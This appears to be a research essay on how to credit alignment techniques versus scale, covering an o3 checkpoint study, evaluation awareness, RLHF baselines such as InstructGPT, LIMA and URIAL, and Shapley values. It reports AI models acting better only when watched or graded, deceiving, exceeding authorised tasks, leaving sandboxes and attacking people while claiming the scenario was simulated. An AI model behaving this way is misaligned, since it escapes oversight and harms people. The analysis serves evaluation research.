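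Both checkpoints started from the same base model, so the base model can't explain this growth. But the late checkpoint might just have been better at absorbing documents and acting on them. To test this, Højmark and colleagues looked at conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership over whether code should use single or double quotation marks. If the late checkpoint acted more on everything it had read, these gaps should have grown too. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, they stayed flat or changed comparatively little, while the gaps that involved the grader tended to grow.

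So training aimed at capability seems to have made o3's good behaviour depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. This is some evidence against the view that alignment comes more or less by default, at least for this kind of training. But the results come from one run, cover only coding tasks, and varied between those tasks. The checkpoints also hadn't been through safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

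The same approach could measure how much an alignment technique contributed. A developer would save a checkpoint just before applying the technique and another just after, and compare the two. Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading models, because companies seldom share their checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues could do it because their study was a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

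### Behaviours that a technique did and didn't target

If two releases are all that is available, it helps to compare a behaviour that the developer tried to change with one that it left alone. Imagine a company that trains its new model not to flatter users but does nothing about invented citations:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 30% | 8% | −22 points |
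| Invents a citation | 30% | 24% | −6 points |

Invented citations fell by 6 points although nobody worked on them, so something general, such as a better base model, probably helped. It may have reduced flattery by about 6 points too. The anti-flattery training would then deserve credit for the other 16 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and use it to study the effects of new laws.

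The calculation assumes that both behaviours would have improved by the same number of percentage points without the technique, which can mislead when they start at very different rates. Suppose flattery had fallen from 40% to 10% and invented citations from 4% to 1%. The calculation would attribute 27 percentage points of the drop in flattery to the technique. But both rates fell by three-quarters, which is what would happen if a better base model had reduced all misbehaviour in the same proportion and the technique had done nothing. Højmark and colleagues compared odds instead of percentages because the features they studied also started at very different rates.

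A technique can also affect behaviour it wasn't aimed at. Anthropic's chats about ethical dilemmas, for example, improved Claude's conduct as an agent. If anti-flattery training made a model more honest in general, it would also reduce invented citations, and the subtraction would give the training too little credit. The subtraction can also give too much credit. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to a different method. A technique that only moves misbehaviour from one kind to another can get far too much credit if the comparison treats the second kind as unaffected.

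The o3 study is the closest published example, since the conflicts without a grader served as the untargeted behaviour. Company documents are less informative. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A general rise in capability doesn't easily explain why some results improved while others got worse, so something more specific was probably involved. But we would need to know which of these areas Anthropic had tried to improve, and how, before crediting a technique.

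### A newer model that fell short

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

This case refutes the claim that each new model from a leading developer will be at least as well aligned as the last. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that more capable models tend to be better aligned, which allows exceptions. It also doesn't show that extra capability caused the problems, since GPT-6.1 Astra presumably differed from its predecessor in training as well. Nor does it much support giving the credit to alignment techniques, because OpenAI had those techniques and they weren't enough for this model.

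The case also shows why a series of public releases can give a false impression of steady progress. Suppose a company trains three models in a row that misbehave in 10%, 25% and 9% of tests, and shelves the second. The public sees a small improvement from 10% to 9%, while the company knows that its methods once produced a much worse model and could do so again. The released models are safer because the company tested them and was willing to delay. The company deserves credit for that screening, but it is little evidence of whether the company has become better at training aligned models. OpenAI's next model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

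### When a model suspects a test

All these comparisons rely on tests, and a capable model may notice that it's in one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then a successor that is only better at spotting tests will appear better aligned. The rate of misbehaviour that researchers measure is

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

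where a is the share of test cases in which the model suspects something. Take a model that breaks the rules 5% of the time when suspicious and 40% of the time otherwise. If it's suspicious in half the cases, the measured rate is 22.5%. Now suppose its successor has exactly the same two rates but is suspicious in 90% of cases. The measured rate drops to 8.5%. In ordinary use, where neither model had any reason to suspect a test, both would break the rules 40% of the time.

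AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it without acting differently, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless.

Anthropic uses a narrower measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines what happened inside the model during an audit, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compared the published figures. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect. A model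 might have become more cautious because it suspected a test, or more reckless because it thought nothing was real.

To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers need to change the model's belief about whether the scenario is real while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing suspicious cases with unsuspicious ones isn't enough, because models are more likely to become suspicious when a scenario looks artificial, and artificial scenarios may differ in other ways that affect behaviour. With suspicion at 96%, there are also hardly any unsuspicious cases to compare.

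The o3 study comes close to doing this. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model partly because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They changed what the model believed about its grader, not whether it believed it was being tested, but the 78-point gap shows how much a belief about the grader can affect behaviour in an unchanged task. They also describe work by Anthropic in which researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed, and it earned less reward in training. Neither result measures how much evaluation awareness contributes to Mythos 5.2's test scores, but they make it hard to assume that the effect is small.

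The July incident is a reminder that believing it is in a test may not always make a model behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the hacking exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This belief could have made it behave worse. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so the belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

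According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up work, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being evaluated explains this. The same uncertainty applies to the sandbox test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its 3.1% rate would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic could also measure how often the model leaves the sandbox when it does not suspect a test.

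## Comparing models with and without the technique: the case of RLHF

The most direct test of an alignment technique compares copies of the same base model, one trained with the technique and the others given a simpler treatment or none. Most published comparisons of this kind for RLHF date from 2022 to 2024. They are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's, but they show how much the credit given to RLHF depends on the baseline. A raw base model is easy to beat, but good prompting can make it hard to beat.

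### InstructGPT and its baselines

In the best-known comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The team then applied RLHF to the supervised model, so InstructGPT had gone through both kinds of tuning.

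At each model size, the team could compare four versions: raw GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt containing a few examples of following instructions, the supervised model, and the RLHF model. Two authors spent an hour each looking for a prompt, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Labellers then judged answers to new prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

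Raw GPT-3 did worst. The answers got better with the prompt, better again with supervised fine-tuning, and best with RLHF. At all three sizes, labellers significantly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. A chart in the paper plots the versions at each size by how often they beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. For RLHF at the largest size, the text gives these rates:

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | How often labellers preferred the RLHF model |
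|---|---|
| Raw GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with the example prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| Supervised on the labellers' own answers | 73.4% ± 2 |
| Supervised on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| Supervised on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

FLAN and T0 are large collections of academic language tasks, written out as instructions. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and both models did slightly worse than the one tuned on OpenAI's own, much smaller set. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because the academic sets mostly contain tasks like classification and short questions, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Some of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from collecting examples that better matched customers' requests, which was the alignment team's work but wasn't RLHF.

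The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from people who were already using an early version of it. The team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3, and the results didn't change much. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

### Which GPT-3 did the small model beat?

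In the most quoted result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later writers disagree about whether that GPT-3 was the raw model or the supervised one.

The larger GPT-3 model that labellers rated below InstructGPT was the raw model, without supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in InstructGPT's tuning on human data, which would be false if GPT-3 had also been tuned on the labellers' answers. They add that the result holds even when GPT-3 gets a prompt containing examples, and they use a separate name, SFT, for the supervised models. Readers probably confuse the two because the chart's vertical axis shows how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which is easy to mistake for the GPT-3 in the caption.

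Labellers preferred the small InstructGPT model to untuned GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

But this result can't be credited to RLHF alone, because the small model had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. Nor does it support the much stronger claim that a small RLHF model beats a large supervised one. It also covers only labellers' preferences. On TruthfulQA, the larger InstructGPT models gave more truthful and informative answers than raw GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than the raw model of the same size.

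### Alignment taxes and bonuses

RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some things. Its scores fell on reading comprehension, on translation from French and on a test of common sense. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. It matters because a developer may skip a technique that makes its models less capable. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by adding a term to the quantity that the training tries to increase:

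objective = r − β log(π / π₀) + γ log π(pre-training text)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a piece of text, and π₀ is the supervised model's probability for the same text. The β term is the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. The new γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding it reduced the drops in performance on every test, and the model did better than GPT-3 on the common-sense test. It still did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

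A few weeks later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the tax depended on model size. Researchers at Anthropic applied RLHF, without a supervised stage, to seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, then tested them on general knowledge, common sense and similar skills. When the questions came without worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average scores but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models, giving them an alignment bonus. When the questions came with worked examples, RLHF made little difference to the large models' scores.

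A worked example shows a model what kind of answer the question calls for. If RLHF helps only when there are no examples, it was probably teaching the model to recognise what the user wants rather than giving it new knowledge. The programming results fit this explanation. RLHF improved the largest code model even though the feedback contained hardly any code, but prompting the untuned code model worked slightly better.

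The comparison may also have been unfair to the small models. Almost all the human feedback concerned answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited models of that size best. The multiple-choice format that Bai and colleagues used also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Training the small models with feedback on their own answers might have reduced their performance less.

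Larger models also handled conflicting aims better. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in training the reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at the smallest size but only 1.5% at the largest. So part of RLHF's benefit came from an interaction between technique and scale, and dividing the credit for that part requires a rule such as the Shapley value.

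RLHF also makes a model safer only if people reward safety. Models that Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to prompt into harmful behaviour than models they trained for both helpfulness and safety. All of them were trained with RLHF, so the difference came from which behaviour was rewarded.

### The case that tuning only brings out what is already there

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it focus on some of the things it could already do. They thought the question might be ill-defined, but they had a clue. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started:

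gain in reward ≈ k √(KL divergence)

They expected this pattern when the changes to the model are small. They also noted that it resembles taking many answers from the original model and keeping only the best. On that reading, RLHF trains a model to give on its first attempt the sort of answer that would otherwise have been its best out of many.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment then teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 750 of them from online forums and how-to guides, without using RLHF.

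People then compared the result, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They found LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

The comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA was built on a different base model, LLaMA, which may have been better. Zhou and colleagues also compared LIMA with a version of Alpaca that they trained from the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples, and people still tended to prefer LIMA. This is good evidence that a few carefully chosen examples can beat many ordinary ones, but it doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because neither model was trained with it.

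Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a method that involves no tuning. They first examined how tuning had changed Meta's Llama-2 model by having the tuned version write an answer and checking, at each word or word-fragment, what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same in 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three in 92.2%. The two versions differed mostly on words of style, such as "However" and "Thank", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

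These percentages can make tuning look less important than it is, because changing one word can change the whole answer. If someone asks how to make a bomb, answers that begin "Sorry" and "Sure" may lead to opposite outcomes, even if the base model would continue each one much as the tuned model does. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of an answer, where such a choice usually happens.

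Then they wrote a prompt, which they called URIAL, to get the same behaviour from an untuned model. It contains general instructions and three examples of good answers, about 670 words in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5:

| Score | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Meta's RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, average | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
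| Llama-2 70B, average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2 7B, safety | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2 70B, safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

On the larger model, the prompt did slightly better than RLHF on average and almost as well on safety. Making the base model ten times bigger did not improve safety, which went from 1.57 to 1.50. But the larger model made better use of the prompt, so scale seems to have helped only when the model was told to be careful.

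However, the prompt relied on what RLHF had already produced. Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on ChatGPT's style, with its lists and polite summaries, which they presumed came from human feedback. They also adapted their instructions from Meta's for its tuned model. URIAL shows that someone who knows what a good assistant sounds like can get a base model to imitate one, but not whether anyone would have known what to ask for without RLHF, or whether others would have built RLHF anyway.

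Prompting also worked less well in longer conversations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, in which the user asks a follow-up question. URIAL's second answers scored significantly worse than those of tuned models, perhaps because its prompt contains no examples of a longer conversation. The same study found that a base model could already follow instructions without URIAL, given suitable settings for how the model picks its words, so a comparison that uses other settings can understate the base model's ability.

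### What the critics found

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), the main complaint is that LIMA and URIAL were mostly tested on chat, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra and colleagues used tasks with answers that can be right or wrong. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for maths, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

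P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b differs between models and tasks. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would take a model from 30% to about 48%. Each further gain takes more examples, but the gains continue after the first thousand, contrary to what the strong form of the hypothesis would predict.

They also looked at the models' mistakes and found that the models had mostly learned the right format after only 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. So if the hypothesis means that a handful of examples is enough, it seems right about style but wrong about reasoning.

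One of their experiments is relevant to how people measure alignment in general. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o preferred the friendly style even though the answers were usually wrong. It did prefer the more accurate copy on questions that took several steps, so such judgements aren't always misleading. But they can be badly wrong, and much of the evidence for LIMA and URIAL depends on them.

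Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), makes a similar objection. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong and says that post-training now does far more than change a model's "vibes", a reputation that his course slides trace back to about 2023. He points to hard reasoning tests and models that now work through a problem at length before answering.

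Lambert still thinks that much of a model's potential comes from pre-training. His publisher, Manning, says his book takes an "elicitation" view, in which post-training draws out and shapes what the base model already contains. Post-training can be difficult and valuable even on this view, since the base model's potential might go unused without it.

Neither objection is mainly about RLHF. Raghavendra and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and the gains Lambert has in mind come in large part from training on problems with checkable answers. The objections show that post-training as a whole does more than change style, but they don't establish how much of the improvement in safety is only a change of style.

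### Measuring how much tuning adds

The two sides were partly arguing about what "knowledge" and "superficial" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a precise form. They measure how much has to be added to a model before it can do a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

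T is a task, such as school maths, and δ is the target score, such as 70%. θ is the model. P is a computer program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or changes to the model's parameters that it contains. The task complexity C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The hypothesis is then that access to a pre-trained model shortens the program needed for many tasks from very long to short.

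This puts LIMA and URIAL on a single scale, because LIMA's small set of training examples and URIAL's prompt are both short programs. It also partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program may be enough for a good score while a near-perfect score needs a much longer one.

With no help, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that small couldn't contain a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

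Getting the best score out of a base model took a much larger program. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, maths scores stopped rising only at a program size of about 6 gigabytes. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, the best scores took roughly 0.6 megabytes in maths and 3 megabytes in following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that less than a kilobyte was enough for strong performance after post-training. On their account, post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pre-training has made possible.

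Post-training also raised the best scores found. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions. The base model may still have had the ability, because a better program that nobody has found might exist. For the same reason, the measured lengths are only upper limits on the true complexity. The developers had also included training data for both tasks in post-training, which could partly explain why so little was needed afterwards.

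Task complexity measures the length of the finished program, not the work needed to find it. Even if RLHF adds only a few kilobytes of information, finding the right ones could have taken tens of thousands of human judgements. A low task complexity is therefore a poor reason to give RLHF little credit.

The study tested models on maths, translation and following instructions. None of these tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, tells the truth when lying would benefit it, or behaves well as an agent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they use "adapting" rather than "aligning" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

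### Is safety training superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did test safety. They trained the last layer of Llama-2 base models to copy the choices of Meta's tuned versions. This layer turns the network's internal activity into a choice of next word. They left all the earlier layers, where most of the processing takes place, unchanged.

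This shallow change alone made the base models as safe as the tuned ones on a set of harmful requests, and it removed all the toxic answers in a separate test. It recovered an average of 58% of the improvement from tuning in maths and 78% in truthfulness. So the safety measured by these tests was more superficial than the ability to reason.

The simpler methods gave very different results on the same harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter base model had an average harm score of 3.84, where lower is safer, and the tuned version scored 1.00. The URIAL prompt lowered the base model's score to 1.29. Tuning the base model on LIMA's examples raised its score to 4.63, presumably because it learned to be helpful without learning when to refuse. Only 13 of LIMA's examples were about harmful requests. In Zhou and colleagues' own test, the much larger LIMA model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive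 prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

The shallow layer can't replace tuning, since Chen and colleagues made it by copying a tuned model. Their result is better evidence about how robust the model's safety is. They cite earlier work that undid a model's safety training by tuning it on as few as ten examples. If a model refuses harmful requests because of a small, superficial change, another small change can make it stop refusing. RLHF would then deserve full credit for the good behaviour in the test, but much less for protecting the model against determined misuse.

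### When alignment work changes the base model

The comparisons so far attribute the base model's behavior to scale and pre-training, and the changes made by tuning to alignment research. But developers can also do alignment work during pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data.

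The team trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. It trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, including news articles, research papers and stories. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well when a lot was at stake.

The team then put each model in situations where an AI could do the right thing or do something that served its own ends. In one, it is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option:

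| What the model read | Situations covered by the added documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Like RLHF, direct preference optimisation learns from people's or models' choices between answers, but it doesn't use a separate reward model. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

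Greater capability can't explain this gap. The models were the same size and had almost the same amount of training, and the extra documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by up to 4 percentage points. The better base model was a product of alignment research, so it would be a mistake to compare the two finished models and attribute the base model's share of the gap to greater capability.

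Credit therefore has to be split in two ways: between pre-training and post-training, and between work meant to make a model more capable and work meant to make it behave well. Either kind of work can happen at either stage. Experiments that compare an RLHF model with its base model measure only the first split. They also miss the effect of anything alignment researchers did to the base model beforehand, because both models share it.

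The result is limited because these are small models, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The 9% and 34% figures also come from the situations that the added documents covered, although the base models did just as well in new ones. The post-training data was mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than about AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

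After post-training, the model first trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad option less often than the one first trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, the effect of post-training depends on the base model, and testing either one alone would miss this.

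### What RLHF adds over each baseline

The 85% win rate over raw GPT-3 makes RLHF look better than it should, because methods that take far less work also beat the raw model easily. As a rough estimate, the formula that links preference rates to reward scores converts an 85% win rate to a lead of about 1.7 points, and the 71% win rate over the prompted model to about 0.9. By this estimate, two people spending an hour each on a prompt closed roughly half the gap between raw GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The margins of error are wide, and people's preferences don't follow the formula exactly, but clearly a good part of the gain was available without any further training.

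Less than two years later, with a better prompt and a stronger base model, URIAL closed the gap on single answers, at least according to GPT-4. RLHF kept an advantage in longer conversations and, with the smaller Llama-2 model, in safety. RLHF therefore adds less over a prompt as base models and prompts improve, partly because people learned from RLHF's results what to put in the prompt.

The supervised fine-tuned model is the fairest baseline for InstructGPT because the two differ only in the reinforcement learning step. Labellers preferred the RLHF model 73.4% of the time. But on tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, RLHF more than doubled the rate of made-up information compared with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports rates of 41.4% for raw GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised models and 17.2% for InstructGPT.

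This may be partly because the supervised models wrote less, which gave them fewer chances to get something wrong. In a separate test for toxic language, the largest supervised model was the least toxic but also the least popular, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its answers were very short. Even so, compared with the supervised baseline, RLHF clearly deserves credit for answers that people like better, but not for making fewer things up.

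## Dividing a gain that needs both technique and scale

RLHF lowered small models' scores on some tests but raised large models' scores. When a technique works better in a larger model, part of the improvement appears only if the developer uses both the technique and the larger model. Statisticians call that part an interaction. Neither factor produces it alone, so people can divide the credit in several defensible ways.

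### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a small and a large base model and an alignment technique that works on either. It tests all four combinations and counts the share of answers that people find acceptable:

| | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 35% |
| Large model | 40% | 85% |

The large tuned model scores 65 points higher than the small untuned one. If the developer applies the technique first and then moves to the large model, the technique adds 15 points and scale adds 50. If the developer moves to the large model first, scale adds 20 points and the technique adds 45. The technique gets less than a quarter of the credit in the first order and more than two-thirds in the second, although the models are the same.

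The technique alone is worth 15 points and scale alone is worth 20, which leaves 30 points that require both:

interaction = 85 − 35 − 40 + 20 = 30

Whichever factor comes last collects all 30. The Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperation, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order:

technique = ½ (35 − 20) + ½ (85 − 40) = 30

scale = ½ (40 − 20) + ½ (85 − 35) = 35

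With two factors, this always gives half of the interaction to each. For any number of factors n, the credit for factor i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

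The size of an interaction also depends on how people measure the effect. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, warns that two causes of a disease may seem to interact when researchers compare differences in risk but not when they compare ratios, or the other way round. If the large tuned model had scored 70% instead of 85%, the technique would have multiplied the score by 1.75 at both sizes, so there would be no interaction in ratios. There would still be an interaction in percentage points, because the technique would add 15 points to the small model's score and 30 to the large model's.

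### Starting from a prompted model

The untuned models may be too easy to beat. Suppose someone writes a good prompt, which raises the small base model to 28% and the large one to 70%. The tuned models still score 35% and 85%. The technique now adds 7 points to the small model and 15 to the large one, for an average of 11:

| Baseline | Total gain | Technique's credit | Scale's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
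| Untuned models | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| Prompted models | 57 | 11 | 46 |

The technique's credit falls by almost two-thirds, although neither the technique nor the finished model has changed. Scale's credit rises because the prompt helps the large model far more than the small one, much as URIAL helped the larger Llama-2 more. So some of the credit that the second row gives to scale depends on the prompt writer's work.

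Shapley values can divide the gain once someone has chosen a baseline, but they can't show which baseline to choose. The second row describes what the technique achieved if the developer would otherwise have released a prompted model. The first row is more useful for measuring how far assistants have come from raw text prediction. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on using Shapley values to explain the output of neural networks, advises researchers to report the baseline with the result, because the choice of baseline changes which question the result answers.

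### Whether to use Shapley values at all

The best argument for Shapley values is that the usual alternative, measuring each contribution by what would be lost without it, produces credits that don't sum to the total gain. In the example with untuned models, removing the technique loses 45 points and removing scale loses 50, which makes 95 points of credit for a gain of 65.

The same method can also give too little credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay on crediting charities for joint work, uses the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz each invented it, and the world would still have had it if either had never lived, so the method gives neither of them any credit. Shapley values give them half each. Such values always add up to the total, treat equal contributors equally, and don't reward anyone for arriving last. They are the only division that satisfies a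 short list of such properties, which is why people often present them as the fair answer.

That uniqueness covers less than it seems to. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) examines methods for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, such as the facts about an applicant behind a loan decision. All the methods used Shapley values, but they gave very different answers because they treated an input as absent in different ways. In a simple model that predicted the progress of diabetes from only three of its ten inputs, one method gave credit to inputs the model ignored.

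This can happen when inputs tend to occur together. It is a serious problem for alignment because larger models have often had more safety work as well. Someone who calculates Shapley values from the records of released models could credit size with the effect of that work. The four-way test avoids this problem because the developer builds every combination.

The answer also depends on how people group the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates children and a small charity sends reminders to parents. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Scale can be split in the same way. Suppose a larger network and more training text are each useless without the other. If they count as two factors instead of one, the technique's credit in the original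 example drops from 30 points to 25.

The Shapley value is usually the wrong number for a practical decision. A developer that has already trained the large model and is considering the technique should expect a gain of 45 points, or 15 if it would otherwise use the prompt. The Shapley value of 30 points is an average of the gains in two different models, so a test on either model would not show it.

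The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a more basic objection in a 1974 essay about genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006). When two bricklayers work on a wall side by side, counting bricks gives each worker's share. That stops working when one worker only prepares mortar for the other, and comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be a senseless way to split the credit. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign a quantity to each one.

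He also warned against using such a division to predict what an intervention will do. Even if genes account for all the differences in a trait within one population at one time, a simple change in the environment could still alter the trait completely. Similarly, a technique credited with only 11 of 57 points could still be well worth improving.

A Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit, and Lewontin is right that it doesn't measure how much of the finished model the technique produced. It can be useful when people have to divide a prize or a budget. For most other purposes the four scores are more informative, since anyone can use them to work out the comparison they need.

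### The same problem in research on capabilities

Researchers have tried for years to work out how much of AI's growing capability came from more computation and data, and how much from better algorithms, meaning better ways of designing and training networks. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values to divide the credit because the effects weren't additive, and found that algorithms had been roughly as important as computation in image classification.

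*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for text prediction, using 231 models. It credited algorithms with 5–40% of the gains and scaling with the rest. The shares depended heavily on which two models the researchers compared. Algorithms got about 19% of the credit for GPT-3's advantage over a 2012 network, 11% over one from 2016, and 7% over one from 2018.

These figures come from a formula fitted to the records of published models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments instead, and measures each improvement by how much computation it saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation is a threefold gain.

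Researchers started with a small modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older one, a method called ablation. They multiplied the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network called an LSTM, and predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. It was measured at 7.9 times. For four changes made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times.

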